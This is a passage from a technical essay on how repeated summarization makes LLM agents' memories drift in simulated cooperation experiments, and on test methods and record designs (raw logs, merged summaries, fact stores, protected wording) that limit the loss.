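| Omission | Did Bo keep his pledge? | No, he took 25 fish. |
| Softening | How serious and how deliberate was it? | The ratings of people who read the log |
| Certainty | Why did he do it, and how is that known? | He gave two conflicting reasons. |
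| Attribution | Who broke the pledge, and who lost by it? | Bo broke it. Ana and Cy lost. |

The reader should answer the attribution question in a separate session, because the first question already names Bo. The last three scores are meaningful only for events still in the summary, so the researcher has to report how many events each score covers.

*Conversational Hallucination Drift*, by Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya, sorts memory failures differently, into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. Three annotators labelled 500 questions and agreed very closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). Confabulation occurred even when the correct answer was in the text the model had loaded, while in cases of omission the model reported that it had not found the answer. These labels describe a model's answers, not the state of the record, and softening, certainty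 inflation and changed attribution might all count as distortion. The high agreement therefore doesn't show that people would agree as closely about whether a betrayal has been softened.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gives each failure exactly one label by asking a fixed series of questions and stopping at the first match. This method would record only one of the errors in "an early misunderstanding about quotas", while separate scores would record them all.

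### Counting rewrites instead of days

The researcher should plot each score against the number of rewrites an event has passed through. Suppose that by day 30 the talkative group's record of day 3 has gone through 12 rewrites and the quiet group's record through six. A graph by day would make the talkative group seem more forgetful. If rewriting alone causes the difference, the two curves should roughly coincide when plotted by rewrites. If they still differ, the researcher can look for other causes, such as how much text each rewrite had to condense.

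An agent that mentions an old event can put it back into the record. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) followed ten facts through more than 100 compactions of a coding agent's history. In one series, 106 of the 108 summaries contained none of the facts. The other two contained all ten because one of the agent's file searches had accidentally brought them back into its context, but they soon disappeared again. The researcher should therefore also count how many times the history has been summarized since an event was last mentioned in the raw text and, in the analysis, separate events that agents keep discussing from those they never mention again.

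Only early events can pass through many rewrites, and they may differ from later events. For example, the first days of a run may contain more new alliances and fewer feuds. A researcher who compares summaries of early and late events could mistake this difference for drift. Following the same events from their first summary to their last avoids this problem. At a few points in the run, the researcher should also write a new summary from the original log, at the same length as the current summary, and compare the two.

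### How much 60 betrayals can show

Suppose that 60 betrayals and 60 kept promises have each passed through ten rewrites. Readers of the summaries recall 27 of the betrayals (45%) and 39 of the kept promises (65%), a gap of 20 percentage points. If all 120 events were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.45 × 0.55/60 + 0.65 × 0.35/60) ≈ 0.089

The 95% interval is then 20 ± 1.96 × 8.9, or roughly 3 to 37 points. This is evidence that betrayals disappear more often, but the true difference could be negligible or very large.

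However, events in one run are not independent. They involve the same agents, one betrayal can provoke the next, and one bad rewrite can remove many of them at once. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, every summary contained either all ten facts or none, so checking all ten gave little more information than checking one.

Treating related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard correction, the design effect:

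design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of events per run and ρ is the correlation between events in the same run. If the 60 betrayals come from six runs of ten and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and the 60 betrayals provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. If the kept promises came from six other runs with the same correlation, the interval for the gap would widen to between −9 and 49 points.

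When both kinds of event come from the same runs, some of these influences cancel out. For instance, an unusually short summary may lose both betrayals and kept promises. The researcher can then calculate the gap between the two kinds of event in each run and treat those gaps as the data. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends using one number for each independent run in experiments generally.

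Suppose the gaps in the six runs are 50, 50, 30, 10, 0 and −20 points. The average is still 20, but the gaps' standard deviation is 28.3, so the standard error is 28.3/√6, or 11.5. With only six runs, the multiplier is 2.57 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from about −10 to 50 points. Because this interval includes zero, we can no longer conclude from the same 120 events that betrayals disappear more often.

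A single run provides only one gap, so it can't show how gaps vary between runs. Summarizing its log several more times would show how much the summarizer varies, which is useful and takes little compute. But each summary would cover the same agents and the same quarrels, so only new runs can show whether the result holds for other histories. With the variation in this example, an interval of plus or minus 10 points would require about 34 runs. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports an experiment of nearly that size, with 30 runs of a simulated technology forum that lasted 30 days each and differed only in the random seed.

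With many runs, researchers can use clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains for tests of language models. With few runs, the usual clustered standard errors give intervals that are too narrow. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters and says that with 11 to 20, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that accounts for the grouping. The team should also choose its main comparison in advance, because testing four scores at many different ages creates many chances for a false alarm.

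### Changes that no new event explains

The answer key covers only the events someone listed. A second test needs no such list and can run after every rewrite. It compares how the old and new summaries describe past events and, wherever the description has changed, searches the new history for a reason.

Suppose summary 6 says that Bo took 25 fish and summary 7 says that he accidentally exceeded his quota. If the agents only traded and talked about the weather between the two summaries, the researcher should flag the change. If Bo repeated his excuse during that time, the new history supports saying that Bo called it an accident, but still doesn't support saying that it was one.

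Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, ran a similar check on 667 summaries of an agent's work with simulated apps. A judge model checked each of the 26,881 entries for a source in the environment's output or the previous summary, and found none for 17.9% of them. The share was 3.4% for exact identifiers and 67.7% for open tasks. The judge was more likely to overlook a real source than to report a false one, so the true shares are probably lower.

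In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent caused the failure by acting on a particular summary entry. The environment's output supported only four of those 29 entries. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary recorded this as an instruction to send the list, so the agent sent every title on it.

Unsupported statements did not build up, though. The first summary of a run contained about 4.3 unsupported plans or decisions, and later ones about 3.8. Only a fifth of these plans or decisions reappeared in the next summary, so the model mostly replaced old unsupported plans with new ones. Unsupported accounts of past events, such as a false reason for a betrayal, may last longer because they don't become obsolete when the agent moves on, as plans do.

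Min and Chen count the previous summary as a valid source, so their check can catch an error when it first appears but not when later summaries repeat it. To find errors that are already in the summary, the researcher has to check the summary against the raw log.

A check that flags memories whose cited passages don't support them may raise false alarms. *Memory Is a Derivation* found support elsewhere in the history for nearly 60% of such memories. Other memories combined plausible facts into a claim that the history did not support. For example, "Bo overfished" and "Bo bought a boat" may both be true without showing that he overfished to buy the boat. Different models disagreed about which memories to reject, so people should review a sample of the flagged memories.

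### Comparing the next decision

A summary may lose many details without changing what an agent does. To test its effect on behaviour, a researcher can copy the simulation at one moment and have the same model decide repeatedly, sometimes with the raw log and sometimes with the summary. The distance between the two sets of choices is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

where P(a) and Q(a) are the shares of samples in which the agent chose action a. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the agent never makes the same choice in both conditions. If Ana cooperates in 5 of 24 samples with the log and 17 of 24 with the summary, the distance is 0.5.

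Two sets of samples can also differ by chance. If Ana's true probability of cooperating is 50% in both conditions, two sets of 24 samples will still differ by about 12 percentage points on average. A researcher can estimate this noise by comparing two sets from the same condition.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, made this comparison in August 2026 with an agent that operates simulated apps. They sampled 24 next actions in each condition and corrected for noise:

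| What the agent received | Distance from choices made with the full history |
|---|---|
| Previous summary and all newer events in full | 0.149 |
| New summary of both | 0.233 |
| Previous summary without the newer events | 0.289 |

The new summary moved the agent 60% of the way from the first result to the third, so it preserved very roughly 40% of the newer events' influence on the next action. The first result also isn't zero, which suggests that earlier rewrites had already changed the agent's behaviour.

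In a cooperation experiment, part of the distance could come from length alone, since many models cooperate less when they see more past rounds. A third condition can separate the effect of length from that of content by giving the agent an accurate summary, corrected against the answer key and as long as the original. Any difference between the agent's choices with the two summaries then comes from their content.

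#### Replaying actions after a rewrite

Min and colleagues also restored the environment at each of 590 compactions and let the agent continue for up to five actions, both with and without the new summary. With the summary, the agent made about 0.11 more blocked or failed attempts at its first action. It also repeated more calls.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?*, reanalysed these data and described one case in which an agent was looking through payment requests. After compaction, four of its five attempts failed because they used variables that the summary described but that no longer existed, and the agent then fetched the requests again. None of the five attempts without the summary had these problems.

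Such a clear result was unusual. The summary increased failed or repeated actions at 344 of the 590 compactions, but each compaction was replayed only three to five times per condition. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp split the replays in half, the two halves' estimates of the harm correlated at only 0.40. The test can therefore compare summarizing methods over hundreds of rewrites, but it can't reliably judge a single summary. First compactions did more harm than later ones, which fits the steep early loss in studies of retention.

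For later compactions, the comparison version contained the previous summary instead of the full log. These replays therefore measure only the harm done by the newest rewrite, because damage from earlier rewrites affects both versions equally. A test for cumulative drift has to use the full log in one version.

*SuffiCE* (2026) describes a cheaper method that doesn't restart the environment. It takes a recorded continuation that the model produced from the full history, calculates how probable each version of the context makes it, and uses

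log (probability given the log / probability given the summary)

The average of this value over many continuations is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two sets of choices differ. Suppose Ana would cooperate with probability 0.2 after reading the log and 0.7 after reading the summary. A replay of a cooperative choice gives log(0.2/0.7) = −1.25, and a replay of a defection gives log(0.8/0.3) = 0.98. Weighting these values by 0.2 and 0.8 gives an average of 0.53. A single replay is weak evidence, since its value can be negative. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't fully provide.

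#### Checking a summary against what the agent does next

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) checks each summary against the agent's own behaviour before adopting it. While one process writes the summary, the agent keeps working from the original text. A judge model then checks whether the summary preserves the plan the agent is following and the facts it has just used. If something is missing or wrong, the system repairs the summary.

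The judge rejected 1.0% to 3.5% of summaries in web research and 5.4% to 8.5% in programming. Task success rose in every setting, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. A version that wrote summaries in the background but skipped the check did about as well as ordinary compaction in a programming test, so the improvement came from the check. About 90% of the failures the team found were omissions.

Chen and colleagues object to tests that compare a summary only with its source, because such tests weight every fact equally. The objection is good when nobody knows what a programming agent will need. But in a cooperation experiment, the researchers know from the start that promises and betrayals matter, so they can prioritize those facts in an answer key.

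*Slipstream* has the opposite weakness. It covers only about two to four steps of the agent's work, and a betrayal from day 3 may not matter until Bo asks for a loan on day 30. A summary could omit the betrayal and still pass every check until then. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that methods that chose sentences for the current question did no better on later questions than deleting sentences at random. A test of a shared record therefore needs questions unrelated to the agents' current activity.

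### Checking the text against exact state

The easiest test is to check the summary against the exact values the software stores. If the summary lists Ana's loan of 7 credits as repaid, ordinary code can look up the transfers and find that she returned only 4. This works for balances, votes, ownership and the location of armies, and it can run after every rewrite.

As the retold story about the lorry showed, a number can stay the same while its meaning changes. A useful check therefore compares complete statements, such as who paid whom, how much and when.

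This test can't detect a betrayal that the summary omits. To catch some of these omissions, the researcher can pick the largest transfers or the most damaging attacks from the software's records and check whether the summary mentions them. The researcher still needs the answer key to check for spoken promises and motives.

Correcting an error during a run changes what the agents read and may change how they behave, so runs with and without corrections are no longer comparable. The team should decide before the experiment starts whether to correct the errors that checks find. If it only wants to measure drift, it should keep the check results from the agents.

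### Rebuilding the hidden history

A summary that preserves a lot of information should help a reader reconstruct the original. *SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a training method. It split an agent's history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hid half of them. A fixed model then tried to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary and the visible blocks. A judge model scored how much of the original the fixed model recovered (recall) and how much of what it wrote was correct (precision). *SumOne* used these scores to train a small summarizing model, with a penalty for long summaries.

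The aim is to increase the information that the summary S adds about the hidden part of the history:

I(S; hidden part | visible part)

Testing for drift by having a model reconstruct hidden passages of the history from the summary doesn't require anyone to write questions in advance. But the model can also guess from the visible passages, so it should make a second attempt without the summary. The difference between the two scores shows what the summary contributed. The scoring also gives a conversation about the weather as much weight as a betrayal of the same length, so a researcher studying cooperation could hide the passages that contain promises and betrayals, including any later mentions of them.

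Reconstruction was also a better training signal than a judge's direct ratings of the summary. On a test of long-term memory, the model trained by reconstruction scored 0.47, the one trained on direct ratings scored 0.36, and the same model without either kind of training scored 0.43. Training on the judge's ratings made the summaries less useful for most of these questions, but it produced the best score on questions about updated facts, 0.71 against 0.43.

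### What model judges miss

Asking a language model whether anything important is missing from a summary doesn't work well. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge on medical notes, each with one deliberate error. Each judge scored the faulty note and its correct version separately. The judges gave the faulty version a lower score for 79% to 94% of notes with an added or altered statement, but for only 50% to 63% of notes with a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%.

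In practice, a judge usually has no correct version to compare against. When scoring single notes, the best judge design flagged 8.3% of notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of perfect notes. Changing the wording or asking several times didn't solve the problem. The judges didn't use extended reasoning, so these rates may not apply to models that do.

Breaking up the task helped. The judge first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one appeared in the note. This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the perfect ones. A single prompt that asked for the same steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Most omissions still went undetected, especially if the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere. The judge has an easier task in a simulation with a good answer key, because it doesn't have to find the facts itself.

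People should still check a sample of the judge's decisions, and the results can be used to correct its totals. Suppose the judge marks 30% of events as missing. In the sample, it catches 80% of the events that really are missing and wrongly marks 5% of those that are present. The estimated true share is

(0.30 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 33%

The sample should include both early and late summaries. If later summaries are vaguer and the judge makes more mistakes on them, its scores will change over the course of the run even if the summaries keep the same facts.

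### Why fluent summaries and good scores prove little

A summary can lose a fact without leaving a gap in the prose, as the last version of the fishing record did. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, agents also rarely admitted that they lacked a fact. When asked to carry out a task, they usually gave a reply that looked complete but left out the needed value or used someone else's.

Search errors can also cause wrong answers. One system stored the whole dialogue, yet its accuracy on facts that had not changed fell by 37 percentage points between sessions 8 and 50. As similar facts accumulated, its search increasingly returned the wrong ones. A researcher who saw only the wrong answers could blame drift, even though the record had never been rewritten.

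Task scores are also unreliable evidence, since the agents studied by Salle and colleagues kept working well after their summaries had dropped the rules. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the full history with summaries, an agent's score fell from 0.52 to 0.48 in web research and from 0.63 to 0.59 in programming. On direct questions about past conversations, the score was 0.47 with the same summarizer and 0.77 with the full history. The loss may be smaller on the tasks partly because the tests used different material, and partly because an agent can look up a lost fact again while it works.

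## Ways of keeping records that limit drift

An agent in a simulated town can look up what Bo told Cy on day 3 only if the designers keep the original record and provide a way to retrieve it. The most useful test of a record design is therefore whether the original record of an event is still available when a summary is rewritten.

| Design | What a later rewrite can reach | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
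|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive summary | Only the previous summary | Lowest of all | Errors carry over |
| Fresh summary from the raw log | Every original event | Rereading the whole log | A single summary also omits and softens |
| Merged summaries | One unchanged summary of each period | Storing and rereading them | Links between periods disappear |
| Search of the raw log | Whatever the search finds | Extra steps for the agent | The agent doesn't search, or the search misses |
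| Facts as separate entries | The stored entries | A model call to write them | Some things never become entries |
| Protected wording | The exact protected sentences | Space in every prompt | The space runs out |

### Correct solutions that turned into bad advice

The most detailed comparison of such designs is *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, by Dylan Zhang and colleagues. Their agents kept lessons about how to solve problems rather than accounts of past events. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote short programs to solve ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The team took 19 puzzles that the model had solved without memory, gave it the correct solutions one at a time, and had it update its lessons after each. After ten passes through the puzzles, the model solved only about 54% of them with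 the lessons in its prompt.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* reports results in which the model still solved about 54% of the problems and failed on about 46%. The main chart shows 10 of 19 solved (52.6%), and the average over ten repeats was 55.8%. Summaries of the study, including the paper's abstract and the opening summary on its project page, often mistakenly give 54% as the failure rate.

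The starting figure of 100% is probably too high. The team picked these puzzles because the model had solved them, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time. A wider set of 33 puzzles gives a fairer baseline. Without memory, the model solved each of them at least once in ten runs, but only 58.5% on average. With lessons in its prompt, it solved 55.1% after one pass and 38.5% after ten. It lost about 20 points in total, about 3 of them after the first pass.

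The schedule of updates also affected accuracy. When the model received the solutions to the 19 puzzles as a batch, it solved 70.0% on average over ten repeats. (The main chart, apparently from a single run, shows this version staying at 100%.) Under the earlier definition of drift, accuracy fell about 14 points more when the model updated the lessons one puzzle at a time than when it wrote them from all the solutions together. On a set of simulated household tasks, updating one at a time instead of in a batch lowered scores by 17 to 38 points.

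GPT-5-mini rewrote its lesson from a single puzzle 50 times. The puzzle's rule was to recolour the largest object, and the first version of the lesson included the phrase "max size". By the fiftieth version, this had become an instruction to find "the maximum value of a derived per-object numeric attribute", without naming the attribute. The instruction was still true, but too vague to identify the right object. A record of the fishery would have the same fault if "Bo took 25 fish against a limit of 10" became "a participant departed from an agreed parameter".

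On other tasks, lessons improved performance at first and then made it worse. In simulated online shopping, lessons from 8 examples raised the success rate from 20% to 64%, but lessons from 128 examples brought it back to 20%. The scores of newer models that managed their own memory also peaked and then fell, by 10 to 22 points over 400 steps. Those declines are somewhat exaggerated, because each peak is the best of many scores on 50 puzzles and so is partly luck. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its score without memory, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished 10 points below theirs.

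#### Which part of the update does the damage

Dylan Zhang's team then gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and changed only what the model could see or do when it updated its lessons. Without memory, it solved 38.6% of the test puzzles.

| How the model kept its experience | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrote old lessons | 43.2% |
| Added lessons and could see the old ones but not change them | 50.0% |
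| Added lessons and could delete old ones | 64.0% |
| Added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the correct solutions as code | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step, but forbidding it gained only 7 points by itself, about as much as scores varied between repeats. Hiding the old lessons gained another 20, bringing the score to 70.0%. The model scored almost the same, 70.4%, when it was given the original solutions in ordinary language instead of code. Lessons that the model wrote directly from the source and never rewrote therefore lost very little.

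A model that can't see the lessons it has already written repeats itself. In a version with eight puzzles per update, it produced almost five times as many entries as when it could see them, and the entries eventually overflowed the context window.

Fewer, larger updates also helped. The model solved 43.2% of the puzzles with forced updates after every puzzle, 47.8% with updates after every 8, and 59.0% with updates after every 32. This is some evidence that rare large rewrites do less harm than frequent small ones, although it comes from puzzle lessons. According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), agents in the AI Village already limit rewriting in this way. They normally add to their memories and rewrite them only when the memories exceed a maximum length. One agent found that the software rejects these rewrites if they are shorter than 7,500 characters, which prevents a single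 careless summary from removing almost everything.

Agents that kept their episodes usually did at least as well as those with rewritten lessons. On the household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 91% of the time with the episodes, 57% to 75% with three methods of writing lessons, and 52% with no memory. Exceptions included Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 74% with one lesson-writing method and at most 70% with episodes on a set of tasks with simulated apps. The tables for both sets of tasks label the episodes "summarized", so a model had apparently condensed each one once. The results are therefore better evidence for keeping a separate account of each episode than for keeping every word.

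### Summaries that nobody rewrites

A fresh summary puts each event through only one rewrite, but the reading adds up. In the simulated year described earlier, with 87 rewrites and 84,000 new tokens before each, the model would read

84,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 87) ≈ 322 million tokens

Recursive summarization would read fewer than 9 million tokens. At 20 cents per million, it would cost less than $2 and the alternative about $64, so a research team could afford either. Length is the harder limit, because by the end of the year the log holds 7.3 million tokens, more than seven times what a million-token window can take.

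Dylan Zhang and colleagues accept this objection to raw records and conclude that agents will eventually need some form of abstraction. But storing a log is much easier than reading it. At roughly four characters per token, the whole year's log is about 30 megabytes, and no reader needs all of it at once.

A cheaper method summarizes each stretch of history once and never changes that summary. The model then writes the overall account from the stored summaries. If each summary has 1,000 tokens, over the year the model reads 7.3 million tokens to write the summaries and 3.8 million in total to reread the growing set before each new account. Reading these 11 million tokens costs just over $2, and each event is rewritten only twice.

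Once the stack is too long to read, the model can merge it in layers. If it merges b summaries at a time and there are n stretches, each event goes through

1 + ⌈log_b n⌉ rewrites

where the brackets mean rounding up. With b = 10 and n = 87, that is three. Under the two loss curves fitted earlier, a first-day fact would have a 32% or 61% chance of surviving three rewrites, and well under 1% for 87. These estimates are probably too high, because squeezing ten summaries into the space of one removes more than an ordinary later rewrite does.

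#### What happened with books

In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 summarize 100 newly published books twice, once by updating a running summary and once by merging summaries of the parts. Readers marked 840 confusing passages in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The running summaries omitted or poorly explained reasons and motives 2.75 times per 100 sentences, compared with 1.21 times in the merged ones.

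However, readers judged the running summaries more detailed in 83% of comparisons, and the merged ones in 11%. The researchers did not measure accuracy systematically, but they found factual errors with both methods when they looked closely at the summaries of one novel. Although the study shows which method produced a clearer story, it does not establish which was more accurate.

Running summaries improved when the model updated them less often. When Claude 2 read 2,048 tokens at a time, 78.6% of its sentences were free of such problems. When it read 88,000 tokens at a time, the share was 90.9%, about the same as for merging. A book of average length takes roughly 93 updates at the smaller size and three at the larger.

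Merging is particularly weak at recording betrayals, because the promise and the breach may fall in different parts. In the Diplomacy game described earlier, nothing in the year of France's offer to Italy shows that the offer will matter, so a model summarizing only that year may leave it out. The merged account would then describe the later invasion without connecting it to the offer.

The merging model can also invent content, and Ou and Lapata (2025) note in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* that repeated merging can amplify it. When they gave Llama 3.1 models relevant source passages during the merge, the summaries of legal and narrative texts improved. A simulation could likewise supply the original messages behind each promise whenever it merges summaries.

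### Searching the original log

Another approach keeps the summary short and lets the agent look up details. In *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026), the software stores every message unchanged and attaches an identifier to each summary that leads back to the messages it covers. Because the software adds these identifiers, a badly written summary can't omit them. Only a helper agent can open the original messages, which keeps long ones from filling the main agent's prompt.

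Ehrlich and Blackman guarantee that the original remains available, but not that the agent will go back to it, and coding agents rarely do. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced old command output with short placeholders and gave the agents a tool to recover it. In 36 of the 64 settings with this tool, no agent used it. Across 32 matched comparisons, the version with the tool scored higher in 15, lower in 14 and the same in three. Salle and colleagues likewise found that saving the old context to a file did not improve scores.

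A coding agent needs the tool less than an agent trying to recall a promise, because it can usually run a command again. But an agent that reads "the fishers have worked together well" has no reason to search for a betrayal. The agents in the AI Village met a related problem on a day when their task was to improve their own memories. Claude Opus 4.7 had sent the same feedback twice despite a rule against it in its memory. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves", and GPT-5.5 then wrote a script that blocks duplicate messages.

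The software can do the searching in a simulation as well. Whenever Bo asks Ana for a loan, the software could fetch all logged pledges between them and put the text in Ana's prompt, whether or not she requests them.

Finding the right passage is also difficult. Ehrlich and Blackman point out that a word search works only if the agent already knows the wording. Bo's pledge, for example, may not contain the word "promise". Search by meaning avoids this by converting texts into lists of numbers and comparing them, but it returns fragments without the conversation around them. It also confuses passages that are nearly alike. When Zahn and Chana used it to search the set of almost identical medical statements from *Facts as First Class Objects*, the top result was right only 20% of the time. A log with hundreds of pledges "to take at most 10 fish" would cause the same problem. Fetching records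 by exact fields, such as the names of the two agents and the day, is safer.

### Storing facts as separate entries

In another experiment, Zahn and Chana tested how well repeated summaries preserve decisions mentioned only once. They placed 20 project rules in an 88-turn conversation, had a model summarize it, added more work and summarized again. Averaged over five runs, the summaries kept 91% of the rules after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three.

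The second and third rounds did more damage than the first, unlike in the coding studies, where the steep loss came first. The summaries also got shorter, as total compression rose from 9-fold to 17-fold and then 31-fold. If these ratios refer to the original conversation, the last summary had about 740 characters, or 37 per rule. Without a fresh summary of the same length for comparison, we can't tell how much of the loss came from repetition and how much from lack of space.

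Each rule differed from the usual choice, such as seven retries instead of three, so a model that had lost a rule would probably use the usual value. Similarly, an agent that has lost the record of Bo's betrayal would treat him as an ordinary neighbour.

Zahn and Chana's alternative stores each fact as an entry with a subject, a relation, a value and a source. The software computes an entry's address from its subject and relation, so it can find the entry directly however many others are stored. The system answered every question about the 20 rules correctly, as expected, because no model ever summarized the entries. With 7,000 facts, a lookup cost $0.002, compared with $0.57 for putting them all in the prompt. Extracting 1,000 facts from text cost $0.36.

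The lookup failed for 20% of questions with unusual phrasing, because the model derived a different address from them. The test facts were also invented measurements with exactly one correct value each, and social events rarely have that form. Bo gave two reasons for taking 25 fish. If the address is "Bo, reason for overfishing", the second reason collides with the first, and the software may replace one with the other. Adding the listener and the day gives two separate entries:

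| Subject | Relation | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo | reason given to Cy, day 3 | he wanted the profit | message from Bo to Cy |
| Bo | reason given to Ana, day 3 | it was an accident | message from Bo to Ana |

Such a store could correct false memories, as a second source did in Kwon's tests, as long as its entries come from the log and not from the summaries. It can't help with anything the extracting model didn't record, such as a threat that nobody stated openly.

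### Protecting the exact words

Promises, breaches and hedges depend on wording, so the software can copy them word for word into each new prompt instead of summarizing them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes this method for coding agents. After every summary, the software restores the standing rules from their original file, along with the user's own messages up to a size limit. The guide also describes a test that runs a deliberately bad summarizer three times and checks after each pass that the protected text is unchanged.

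Asking a model to preserve text is less reliable than having software copy it. *Use and Disuse* (2026) prompts the model to retell the story in less detail each time but to shorten nothing in its list of lasting knowledge. The model still writes that list out again each time, and it also chooses which statements go into it.

Exact copies eventually fill the available space. If the town produces two pledges a day and each takes 40 tokens to record, a 10,000-token allowance is full after 125 days. If the software then drops the oldest entries first, as some coding agents do with old messages, Bo's breach on day 3 will be among the first entries lost.

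*Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) offers a more flexible scheme. For each item, the software keeps the exact text, writes a summary, leaves a pointer to the original or removes the item from view. It always keeps the full log, and if it can't verify that a pointer leads to the right version, it restores the exact text. If the necessary material doesn't fit, it records that fact. In the fishery, open pledges and breaches could stay in full, while fulfilled pledges become pointers.

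Exact words can mislead without their context. If Ana told Bo on the morning of day 3 to take whatever he needed, a protected copy of his pledge wrongly makes him look guilty. A list of breaches at the top of every prompt may also affect behaviour, since agents in Liu and colleagues' experiments often cooperated less when they could see more past defections. Listing kept promises in the same form would at least avoid showing agents only the breaches.

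### Who decides what counts as a betrayal

Separate entries and protected wording both require someone to choose the categories in advance. Anyone filling in a field called "promise broken" has to decide cases that people could reasonably dispute. In the Diplomacy game, France said it could discuss a demilitarized zone if Italy withdrew, and Italy did. An invasion a year and a half later could count as a breach of that offer, or the offer could have expired by then. A designer who settles this before the run partly determines how many betrayals appear in the results.

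Categories that a model invents during a run can be incomplete or mix unrelated cases. In the puzzle experiments of *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, a model that was free to manage its memory needed 568 examples before its store covered all six types of puzzle. When it had to write lessons after every batch, it often merged examples of different types. One lesson about objects inside a frame included steps from two unrelated kinds of puzzle. A model that sorts social events early in a run could similarly group a broken promise with a failed plan.

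Recording events with little interpretation makes it easier to judge them later. An entry can record who said what to whom, what each agent then did, and where both appear in the log. Researchers can decide afterwards whether one agent betrayed another, compare several definitions of betrayal, and mark disputed cases. The choice of fields still affects what is easy to find, but if the log exists, researchers can return to the original events to apply a new category.

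### Whether simulated people should forget

People forget promises and old quarrels, so a simulated town whose residents remember everything might be a poor model of human cooperation. Some designers deliberately make their agents forget. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) cites a system by Zhong and colleagues in which older memories fade unless the agent rehearses them.

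This is a good reason to limit what agents remember, but it doesn't justify losing the experimenter's record. The two can follow different rules. For example, a designer could let each private memory survive for t days with probability

e^(−t/s)

where a larger s means slower forgetting. With s = 20, Ana has a 22% chance of still remembering Bo's betrayal after 30 days. If talking about it early on raises s to 40, the chance is 47%. The software can log when each memory disappears, and the researcher can repeat the run with a different s. At s = 20, a memory survives each night with probability 0.95, so the q in the earlier condition for cooperation becomes a known setting instead of an accident of the summarizer.

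Repeated summarizing offers no such control over which events are kept. Whether a betrayal stays in the summary depends on how much the other agents said, where it appears in the log and how the prompt describes the task. The resulting losses may not resemble human forgetting. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, recommends storing events with their time, participants and source, and warns against treating terms borrowed from psychology as evidence that models remember as people do.

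Designers may also want the town's shared record to fade, as village gossip does. They can apply a forgetting rule to the copy that agents read and leave the raw log unchanged.
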